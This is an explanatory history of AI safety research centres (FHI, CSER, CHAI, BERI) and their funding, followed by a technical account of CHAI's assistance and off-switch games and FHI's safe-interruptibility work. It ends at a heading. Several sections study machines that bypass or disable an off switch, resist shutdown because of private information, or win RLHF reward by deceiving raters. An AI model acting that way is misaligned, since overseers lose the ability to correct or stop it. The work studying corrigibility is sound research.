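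The centres also differed in whether money or university backing came first. At Oxford the money came first, because Martin's gift created the School that funded FHI. CSER had Cambridge's name in 2012 and CRASSH's support in 2013, but its first large grant did not begin until 2015. CFI also had internal backing before it had money, because Cambridge could send the Leverhulme Trust only one bid and chose the one on AI. At Berkeley, Russell had his post long before the grant, but he would not announce a centre without new money.

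Cambridge gave up the chance to send a different proposal when it chose the AI bid, which is the strongest evidence that a university was willing to sacrifice something for the subject. The selectors may have thought AI risk was important, or they may only have thought the bid suited a competition for "disruptive" ideas.

The universities were more cautious about hiring. They let the centres recruit for a new subject, but researchers still needed credentials in an established discipline. FHI's candidates had to satisfy outside faculty members on the appointment panels, which Sandberg says limited some of its choices. The centres' 2015 advertisements were more flexible. FHI did not ask safety applicants for experience in the subject, and CSER let applicants propose their own projects.

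### Did donors buy respectability?

Critics accuse wealthy people who feared AI of paying universities to make their fear look like an academic finding. The founders themselves said they wanted the universities' prestige to help the subject. Price wanted Cambridge to make it respectable, and Open Philanthropy hoped that a centre at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within AI research. Founders and critics agree that university names would raise the subject's standing, but disagree about whether the subject had earned it.

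A few donors also had several roles. Tallinn, who paid for CSER's first activities, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose grants supported Russell, FHI and the joint Oxford and Cambridge centre. In 2015, an observer could easily have mistaken his support for several independent endorsements.

In the founders' defence, their views predated the funding. In his 1994 textbook, Russell asked what would happen if AI succeeded, and Rees and Bostrom both published on catastrophic risk in 2003. This is good evidence that donors did not buy their opinions. But donors can still shape a field by choosing which sincere people to fund. A professor who thought AI risk was exaggerated was unlikely to receive $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy to start a centre.

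The objection is weaker for CFI and FHI, which had Leverhulme and European money, than for CHAI, which still relied mainly on gifts from sympathetic donors. But public money can steer research too. European funds had led FHI to spend years on human enhancement, which it considered less urgent. Public research councils normally use panels of assessors and published criteria, though, while a private foundation can leave decisions to a handful of staff. Open Philanthropy narrowed this gap by publishing its reasons, including its doubts about FHI's management.

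According to Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what computer science researchers can say in mainstream publications. If so, acceptance at a leading AI conference is weaker evidence of independent approval than it seems. The same would be true for research on many other AI topics, since companies employ a large share of the field's researchers.

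### A closed community

Burrell and Metcalf made this argument in their introduction to *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the online journal First Monday. The issue included the most detailed study of the AI safety community's culture, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), which Shazeda Ahmed wrote with four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

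Ahmed and her colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and artificial general intelligence had merged into one community. They examine how it sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

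They illustrate the process with an imagined computer science student. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about AI. She wants to do good, so she takes a job building language models, and she reads safety papers from the same forums in her spare time. At each step the community gives her a moral reason to act and the ideas she uses to decide what to do. Its members also work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so people who appear to advise a government independently may have learned from the same sources.

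The study is better evidence about the community that later formed around the subject than about the founding of the four centres. It discusses forums, forecasts and prizes, which operate largely outside universities, and new money, much of which arrived in 2022. But records from the founding years show similarly close ties. Nick Beckstead, who investigated Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to FHI, had written a 2014 FHI report with Bostrom and others, which Sandberg lists in his references. CHAI chose most of its workshop guests on the recommendation of past guests. Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER later criticised the field from within.

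The community's close ties do not show that its claims are false, but people who share assumptions are less likely to notice a mistake in them. If Beckstead and Bostrom both overestimated a risk, Beckstead's review would not have corrected the error. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out the community's reliance on trust and reputation, which Ahmed and her colleagues had already noted. As a remedy, it proposes a code under which researchers publish their materials and disclose their tests, so that outsiders can check the claims.

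Other critics ask whose interests the community considers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) repeats the point about overlapping funders and follows Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in tracing AI safety's ideas to a second wave of eugenics. Bostrom and Sandberg's involvement in transhumanism makes this relevant to FHI. An argument's history does not determine whether it is sound, and Russell's case against fixed objectives does not depend on transhumanism. But the critics also complain that developers wrote their safety rules without consulting the public, and that complaint would apply wherever the ideas came from.

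Defenders point out that the field was small for years, so its members knew one another. Trust also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently chose applicants for a new team, told Transformer that vetting strangers took far more work than hiring people he already knew. Transformer depends mainly on funding from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so its criticism of the donor network is slight evidence that recipients can criticise the donor.

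One study suggests that AI safety and AI ethics researchers both work mostly among themselves. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to classify authors as working on safety, ethics (such as bias and fairness) or a mixture. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Safety researchers worked with other safety researchers in 73.5% of collaborations, and ethics researchers worked with other ethics researchers in 68.2%.

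The gap between the two fields is modest, though the method may understate it. Just over half of the authors with at least two papers matched keywords from both fields. The safety group also included research on robustness, which many people study without any interest in existential risk. These figures therefore cannot show how insular the group around FHI or CHAI was.

### Rules on hiring and spending

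The faculty rules that made FHI part of Oxford also limited whom it could employ. Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to appoint senior staff from outside philosophy, a serious problem for an institute that wanted experts on machine learning and disease. It was also very hard to hire candidates without a conventional career background, such as a postdoctoral post at an elite university. In several cases, he says, this practically prevented FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups.

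University administration slowed FHI's spending. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account within the faculty. One administrator jokingly defined the work of reading and writing that many emails as a unit called "the Oxford". The faculty's limited capacity to hire, and later its hiring freeze, also left much of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant unspent.

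These rules existed because a public institution needs to show that it has spent money properly and has not simply given jobs to its staff's friends. Critics of a closed community might also want an outsider on an appointment panel as a check. The rules were difficult for FHI because the panels could judge a philosopher's publications more easily than the promise of someone who wanted to start a new subject.

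### The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

CHAI had similar but smaller problems with Berkeley. CHAI arranged its first workshop, in May 2017, at short notice and outside normal working hours, so university staff could not help set it up. It also relied on Smitha Milli, an incoming doctoral student, to update its website, which left her less time for research.

Andrew Critch, who was also helping to launch CHAI, founded a charity called the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) to give university researchers free services. BERI became a legal entity in February 2017 and was independent of any university. It hired an events coordinator for the workshop and a web developer who usually made changes the same day.

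In its grant proposal, BERI (2017) said it could act faster than a university because it could try several contractors on small projects, typically for two months, and keep the best. A university usually has to run a longer process before anyone starts. BERI could also pay for work that does little for an academic career, such as reproducing published results, turning theoretical algorithms into usable software, or drawing diagrams. A software engineer may be glad to build something that works even if it doesn't lead to a paper.

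BERI's first outside grant shows how much personal trust mattered. Critch asked for $50,000. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017), the fund gave all it had, $14,838, and other effective altruist money supplied the rest. The grantmaker knew Critch, believed he could make the idea work, and did little to check whether someone else would have funded it. BERI had been created to offer this kind of quick decision, but the grant also fits the critics' description of a community that funds people it knows.

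BERI then proposed an 18-month budget of $162,490 for its own operations and $241,400 for contractors to help CHAI. Open Philanthropy paid the full $403,890 in July 2017. Its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* says that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on support. Daniel Dewey, formerly of FHI, investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy later added $250,000 for machine learning engineers after professors and students said such engineers could help CHAI make more progress.

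The evidence for BERI's early usefulness comes mainly from its own proposal, which quotes a grateful Berkeley administrator and Milli. BERI planned to record requests, hours worked and researchers' satisfaction, but share the results only with funders. Outsiders could not easily judge whether the money would have done more good if spent on another postdoctoral post.

Other university groups wanted BERI's help. FHI expressed interest in 2017, and Open Philanthropy later paid for BERI's work with Anca Dragan's laboratory, Dylan Hadfield-Menell's research group and an Oxford programme on AI governance. But the arrangement increased the centres' reliance on familiar donors. By July 2022 Tallinn had given BERI more than $7 million and Open Philanthropy more than $3.3 million, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. BERI could use that money to hire an engineer or run a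 workshop, but the centres still needed their universities to appoint professors and award doctorates.

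## Machines that are unsure what people want: CHAI's theory, 2016–2026

CHAI's central idea is that a machine should try to give people what they want while remaining unsure what that is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell expressed this idea mathematically in June 2016, two months before the centre opened. Other researchers soon found conditions under which the theory fails. Until 2025 the theory worked only on very small problems, and by then AI companies were training their assistants differently.

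### The assistance game

Russell had hoped that machines could learn human values through inverse reinforcement learning. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this plan wrongly assumes the owner behaves as if the robot were not there. Someone who wants a robot to learn will not only make coffee efficiently in front of it but also show it where she keeps the spare coffee, and the robot may ask her what a button does.

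Their alternative was a game for two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It has these parts:

- **S**, the possible states of the world.
- **A_H** and **A_R**, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- **T(s′ | s, h, r)**, the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the human does h and the robot does r.
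- **Θ**, the possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, describes what this human wants.
- **R(s, h, r; θ)**, the reward that both players receive.
- **P₀(s, θ)**, the probability of each starting state and parameter, which both players know.
- **γ**, a number from 0 to 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Chance picks the starting state and θ, and only the human sees θ. In each round both players see the state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and collect the reward. Together they try to maximise the expected total:

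E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, hₜ, rₜ; θ) ]

The human and the robot share a reward, which is higher if the robot learns θ. The human therefore has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, so nobody has to program these as separate goals.

Games in which several players hold private information are extremely hard to solve, because each player must reason about everything the others may have seen. An assistance game is easier because θ is the only secret. Imagine a coordinator who sees whatever both players can see. Before each round the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule of the form "if θ is this, do that". The coordinator then faces a decision problem for one agent with part of the situation hidden, which is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has only |S| × |Θ| states. The robot also needs to remember very little. It can act optimally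 on the current state and its belief about θ, which it updates by Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(human's action | state, θ)

The number of rules is still a difficulty. If the human has three actions and θ has ten possible values, the coordinator must choose among 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules in every round. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. The method also works for humans who are not perfectly rational.

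### Why it pays to teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an example about office supplies to show the value of teaching. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she likes staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, a robot that expects her to teach will infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making two staples leads to a total value of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each leads to 51, so one of each is better when θ is between 41/92, or about 0.446, and, by symmetry, 51/92.

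They also tested teaching in a simulation. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for half the available time, and the robot then started from a random square and steered itself. The human either collected as much reward as possible or chose a route to show the robot which areas were valuable. The researchers tried 500 random sets of reward parameters, with either 3 or 10 features describing the grid. Their main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by not knowing θ.

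The instructive routes did better on regret and on both of the other measures (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 in every case, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference). No real people took part, so the result shows that teaching helps this kind of robot, but not that its owner would teach it well. In a follow-up, the robot learned best when it expected its teacher to be good but imperfect.

### The off-switch game

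Russell had argued that a machine with a task to finish has a reason to stop people from switching it off. A machine that instead lets the people responsible for it correct it or switch it off is called corrigible. Researchers at MIRI had tried to produce corrigibility in 2015 by adjusting a machine's utility function, but at best they could make the machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. In its work on safely interruptible agents, FHI studied how a machine could keep learning properly despite interruptions. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues examined when a machine would have a reason to leave the switch working.

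The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first, and its choices have these values:

| Robot's choice | If the human presses the switch | If she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the switch | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's beliefs, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. The result is worth max(U, 0), so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average must therefore be at least as large as E[U] and 0 too. The robot's incentive to wait is

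Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) ≥ 0

It is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

For example, suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human prevents the bad outcome. The extra 4 is the value of her information.

A machine that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting. If it knows that U is +10, acting is worth 10, and waiting is also worth 10 as long as the human is rational. If she might press the switch by mistake, waiting is worth less. A machine certain that U is −10 can switch itself off. Unjustified certainty is dangerous because a machine that is wrongly certain of U has the same reasons to bypass the switch as one that is right.

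The human's choice must also depend on U. If the switch were triggered at random, leaving the robot running with probability p, waiting would be worth pE[U], which is never more than the better of the other two choices. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restated the model in standard game theory, with U drawn at random before the robot moves.

### When the human makes mistakes

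Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. If U is +10, she allows the action with probability 1 − e. If U is −10, she allows it with probability e. In the example, waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Waiting is worth more than acting at once, which is worth 2, only if the error rate e is below 0.4. Waiting is worth 5 at an error rate of 0.1 but only 1 at 0.5, so at the higher rate the robot would ignore her.

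Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a human who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. She allows the action with probability π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where β is 0 for a perfectly rational person and grows as her choices become more random. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how strongly her permission responds to changes in U, and C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The robot gains more from waiting when it is less certain and she has better judgement, and loses more when its estimate strongly favours one choice and she often overrides it. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer her an off switch, because it has good information about what it should do and she does not.

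Designers cannot solve this by making a machine as uncertain as possible, because the machine would then be useless. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less valuable, and its value fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. The model also leaves out other ways to learn about U. With another source of information, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

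### Treating instructions as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to reward functions that people write down. In the paper's example, Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on dirt and grass and never thinks about lava. When the robot later encounters lava, its reward function gives no reliable guidance, and the robot may drive into it.

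The researchers proposed that the robot treat Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants. She probably chose it because it produced good behaviour in the places she had in mind. Let w be a possible set of true weights on features such as grass and lava, and let φ be the average features of the robot's path when it follows Alice's stated reward in training. The robot then calculates

P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

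A larger β means more trust in Alice's skill as a designer. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward function she could have written. There was no lava in training, so its entry in φ is 0 and its weight affects neither the exponential nor Z. A weight of −100 on lava therefore explains Alice's choice just as well as a weight of 0, and the robot remains uncertain about how she feels about lava.

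This knowledge is useless if the robot maximises expected reward, because it would then act as if the average weights were the true ones. The researchers instead had the robot sample several possible sets of weights and choose the path whose lowest reward across those sets was highest. In their test world, Lavaland, training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps were 5% lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no label for lava and saw only 50 numbers describing each square.

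The cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the stated reward literally. When two sensors that had agreed in training began to disagree, it headed for a target that both detected. Both robots did worse when Alice defined her reward with a classifier that could label terrain only as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which hurt the literal robot's performance. The cautious robot's inference was harder because it had to reason from behaviour planned on terrain the classifier had already labelled.

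A robot so cautious that it avoids everything unfamiliar will also miss an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought it would be better for the robot to ask Alice. They assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxed this assumption, allowing any true reward for which the robot can do the Bayesian calculation at least approximately.

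### Should the machine ever disobey?

CHAI's researchers thought a machine should sometimes disobey orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that uses each order to improve its estimate of θ, the human's preferences, and then takes the action that looks best. If its model of the human is correct, this robot serves her at least as well on average as one that always obeys, which can do no better than her own decisions. The two do equally well only if she is perfectly rational.

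Much depends on whether the robot's model is correct. Suppose a cleaning robot's model includes dust and electricity but not noise. If its owner tells it to stop vacuuming at midnight, the robot may treat the order as a mistake and carry on, because neither dust nor electricity explains it. In simulations with 10 actions and 10 features, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still learned to do well. They concluded that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

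They also gave the robot a way to detect missing features. It obeys its first ten orders while checking how often its own estimate, based on one order, would have led it to take the same action. With a suitable learning method and an adequate set of features, the robot should nearly always agree with the orders. If it often disagrees, it probably lacks a feature that the human is using, and it should go on obeying. This check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them when none were.

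In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) thought such precautions overlooked the purpose of an off switch. He considered a machine whose programmers had made an error in the reward function. The true value of a risky action is 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the action is worth either 2 or −50. A safe alternative is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the machine calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is more than 1 for either value of θ, so it takes that action whatever anyone tells it.

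The −50 outcome occurs 5% of the time, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. The other 95% of cases add at most 1.9, so building the machine is a mistake. Adding an off switch does not help if the machine decides whether to obey it, because the faulty machine is confident that continuing is better. If the programmers hard-code it to obey, the human can ask for the safe action and shut down the faulty machines. The expected value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

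Even a hard-coded switch may fail if the machine can avoid situations in which the switch works. Carey tried giving the machine a reward for shutting down equal to its expected reward for continuing. This worked when avoiding the switch left the machine worse off, but failed when avoiding it brought even a small benefit.

This objection does not refute CHAI's theorems, which assume that the machine's beliefs about θ are correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves warned that an overconfident machine would be hard to correct. But people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake, and a check for missing features would not catch all other errors. The theory is therefore better as a reason for a well-built machine to accept correction than as a replacement for a switch that works whatever the machine believes.

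Later critics looked for corrigibility that requires less of the machine. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result applies only to a machine already trying to maximise a human's utility, and that nobody knows how to guarantee a machine will do this. It proposes a change that designers could make to any goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces uncertainty about preferences with a small set of separate utilities. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's proposal for a machine with no preference between futures of different lengths. Such a machine would have no reason to prevent a shutdown, even if it were certain of its goal.

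### Modelling irrational people

All the Berkeley models need an account of how a person's wishes lead to her actions. If that account is wrong, the machine can draw the wrong conclusion from good observations. Evans worked on this problem at FHI.

Researchers knew that their standard models of behaviour were wrong in most applications, as *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) acknowledges. Some tried to add human weaknesses to the models by hand, and others tried to learn a model from data. Neither approach will produce a perfect model, so it matters how much damage a small error does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out the conditions under which a model tolerates small errors in general, and finds that none of the three main models of behaviour meets them.

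*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that it may be prohibitively difficult to guarantee accurate inferences in the real world. This is a serious problem for Russell's hope of provably beneficial machines. It matters less for a machine that only has to be useful, because its designers can test it with real people.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further with a philosophical objection, drawing on Isaiah Berlin's view that some human values cannot be compared on a single scale. If he was right, a person may have no true utility function for the machine to discover. A machine that is unsure which utility function she has still assumes that one exists. The off-switch game needs a weaker assumption, that she can judge whether a proposed action is better than doing nothing. But she may be unable to do even that when the action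 sacrifices one important value for another.

### When the machine knows something the human does not

In the original off-switch game, the human knows exactly what the proposed action is worth. This assumption becomes less realistic as machines learn to do work that people cannot easily check. In 2025, Garber and colleagues dropped it and let each player see only part of the situation. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports their finding that private information can lead even a machine that shares the human's goals to resist shutdown.

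In one example, a robot wants to run a program. Only the robot knows whether it has the tested or the untested version, and only the human knows whether her computer is new or old. The four combinations are equally likely, and the robot cannot tell her which version it has.

| | New computer | Old computer |
|---|---|---|
| Tested version | +5 | +1 |
| Untested version | +5 | −5 |

If the robot always asks, a human with an old computer expects an average value of (1 − 5)/2 = −2 from running the program, so she refuses. For a robot with the tested version, asking is therefore worth 5/2 = 2.5 on average, while running the program immediately is worth (5 + 1)/2 = 3. The robot does best by bypassing her, even though they have the same goals. With the untested version it should still ask, because she can prevent the −5.

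The problem would disappear if the robot could reliably tell her which version it had. But real systems may know things too complicated to explain, or that the human cannot verify. This weakens the original result where oversight matters most, since an off switch is especially valuable when a machine is more capable than the people in charge of it.

### AssistanceZero

For years researchers solved assistance games with about ten or fewer possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Russell and Dragan were co-authors, and a grant to CHAI helped pay for the work. The game is a simplified version of Minecraft in which a human builds a house from blocks on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, with an assistant that cannot see the plan. Both players gain a point for each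 block correctly placed or removed and lose one for each mistake.

The team first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, because it didn't know the plan and lost points for most of what it built. Giving it credit only for its own actions helped slightly, but the researchers warned that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might then stop the human from acting so that it could do the work itself.

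Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the plan from deciding what to build. It adapts AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. A neural network proposes actions, estimates how well the game is going, and predicts both which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. AssistanceZero uses these predictions to search ahead without access to the plan.

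The team also needed a simulated human to train it with. Simulated builders that maximised reward finished at least 99% of a house in ten minutes, whereas real people finished 80%. The researchers recorded five people over 18 sessions, trained a model to imitate them, and added some planning to keep small errors from building up. This model finished 75% in ten minutes. It is a practical way to account for human irrationality, although the model only had to predict how people place blocks.

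The simulated human then built houses with assistants trained in three ways:

| Assistant | Human's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict human actions | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of two AI assistants, and with an expert human, in random order. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They especially liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the rest.

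The experiment shows that uncertainty about a goal can make an assistant more useful in a fairly complex task. It did not test whether the assistant would accept being switched off. Its designers also knew what kind of plan the human would have, because they drew the plans from a collection of houses, and nobody has a similar collection of everything people value.

Two papers from July 2026 continue the mathematical work. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to each learn a nearly optimal strategy over repeated interactions. This addresses a gap in the 2016 theory, which assumed that the two could agree on their strategies beforehand. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* studies players who take turns, and stresses that the meaning of an action depends on the human's whole strategy. In the office supplies example,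 one paperclip and one staple mean that the human is exactly indifferent between them if she thinks only of her own turn, but only approximately indifferent if she is teaching the assistant.

### What the AI companies used instead

AI companies settled on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes an early form of the method. A system tries different behaviours, people say which of two short clips they prefer, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The system then trains to do what that model predicts people will prefer. With chatbots, people compare written answers.

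RLHF and assistance games share the premise that designers cannot write down what people want, so machines should learn it from people. Companies did not necessarily take this premise from CHAI. Russell had worked on inverse reinforcement learning since the 1990s, before CHAI existed, and the main 2017 paper on learning from human preferences had six authors, none of them a CHAI founder. CHAI did have some contact with companies, since Abbeel listed both Berkeley and OpenAI as his employers on the off-switch paper.

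RLHF, the companies' standard method, left out most of what was distinctive in CHAI's theory. In an assistance game, the human is a player with her own reasons for acting, and the machine keeps learning about her while it works. In RLHF, people mainly supply ratings during training, and the system optimises one estimate of what they like. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, this gives a chatbot little reason to ask what a user means, because raters usually judge a single answer. It can also reward deception, since an answer that fools the rater scores as well as a correct one. In an assistance game, the machine is rewarded only for giving the human what she wants, so fooling her brings no reward by itself.

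RLHF had a large practical advantage, however, because companies could apply it to language models without simulating the user in detail or searching through possible conversations. Laidlaw and colleagues admitted in 2025 that most researchers had dismissed assistance games for complex tasks. They did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, which is hard to apply to a two-player game, so their results do not show that AssistanceZero would do better.

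CHAI's influence is easier to see in academic work on how machines should behave. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), for example, cites the assistance game and the off-switch game when it argues that an AI assistant should stay uncertain about its user's preferences and let her redirect or stop it.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proposed a way to train language models with an assistance game. Each message would count as an action, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Fooling the simulated user would not help the assistant, because the judge would know the real goal. A coding assistant could be scored on hidden tests, which would give it a reason to look for bugs that the user had not noticed. But the assistant could still score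 well by fooling the judge or exploiting gaps in the tests, so the designers would again depend on a measure of success that might be wrong.

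## Technical safety research at Oxford, 2015–2019

CHAI's off-switch game gives a machine a reason to wait for a person's decision. At FHI, Stuart Armstrong instead examined what a machine that learns by trial and error will learn from being stopped. His colleague Owain Evans studied how to infer people's preferences from choices they may regret. Eric Drexler questioned whether advanced AI would be a single agent with goals of its own.

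### Learning from interruptions

A warehouse robot earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside to keep it dry, so it earns nothing. These shutdowns lower the average reward for going outside to 0.5 points, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which the operator did not intend. In the same way, a robot that loses reward whenever someone presses its stop button may learn to disable the button.

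The example comes from *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau, who worked at Google DeepMind, and Armstrong. Armstrong had earlier suggested giving a machine extra reward to make up for an interruption. Deleting the interrupted episodes from the robot's experience, another possible remedy, is also likely to bias what it learns.

In the 2016 paper, an interruption is a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour and not an event in its surroundings. It has three parts:

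- **I(h)**, a number from 0 to 1, determines whether the robot's history so far, h, calls for an interruption. It might be 1 if the operator has pressed the button or the robot is close to a cliff.
- **π_INT** is the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that takes over. It might tell the robot to stop or back away.
- **pₜ** is the probability that a called-for interruption takes effect at step t.

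At each step the robot follows π_INT with probability pₜ × I(h), and otherwise follows its own policy, π. pₜ has to start below 1, because a robot that always stops at the same place never finds out what lies beyond it. pₜ then rises towards 1.

Let π* be the best possible policy when nobody interrupts, and let V(π, hₜ) be the reward that a robot can expect if it follows π without interruption from history hₜ onwards. The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every I and every π_INT, some schedule of pₜ rising to 1 gives

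V(π*, hₜ) − V(π, hₜ) → 0

where the histories hₜ come from a robot that people have been interrupting. In other words, however often people have stopped it, the robot ends up acting as well as if nobody would ever stop it again. A weaker version of the definition requires only that the average gap shrinks to zero.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target. If the robot receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the targets are

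Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the robot actually takes next

Here γ is the weight on later rewards. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the robot will take the best action next, whatever it really does. Sarsa learns the value of the robot's actual behaviour, including anything an operator makes it do.

Orseau and Armstrong use an example that amounts to two rooms. In the first room, action a gives the robot a reward of 1 and moves it to the second room, while action b gives 0.9 and keeps it there in the first. In the second room, a gives 1 and b gives 0. The operator interrupts only in the second room, forcing the robot to take b half the time. The discount factor γ is 0.5, so each reward counts half as much as one a step earlier.

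Without interruptions, always choosing *a* is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and always choosing *b* in the first room is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the robot should choose *a*. With interruptions, the second reward arrives only half the time, so *a* is worth at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75. Sarsa therefore settles on *b*, and its robot stays permanently in the first room, where the operator never interrupts it.

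Q-learning avoids this mistake. When the operator forces b in the second room, the robot learns that b is a poor action there. But it bases the value of entering the room on the best action available there, which is still a. Its estimates for the first room approach 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 for a and 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for b, so it keeps choosing a.

Sarsa needs only a small change so that, after an interruption, it updates its table with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed. Both proofs assume that the robot can get from any state to any other and tries every action infinitely often.

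Orseau and Armstrong also proved the weaker property for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offered this agent, which no real computer could run, as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. In their schedule, a called-for interruption fails at step t with probability 1/log(t + 1), which is still about 7% after a million steps.

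The counterexample is narrower than it sounds because the paper assumes that the operator has written a correct reward function. If the function is wrong, a safely interruptible robot learns nothing from being stopped and returns to the same bad behaviour when the interruption ends, so the warehouse robot would keep going out in the rain. Safe interruptibility also gives the robot no reason to protect its button, so it might still break the button by accident while doing its job.

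### A "kill switch" in the newspapers

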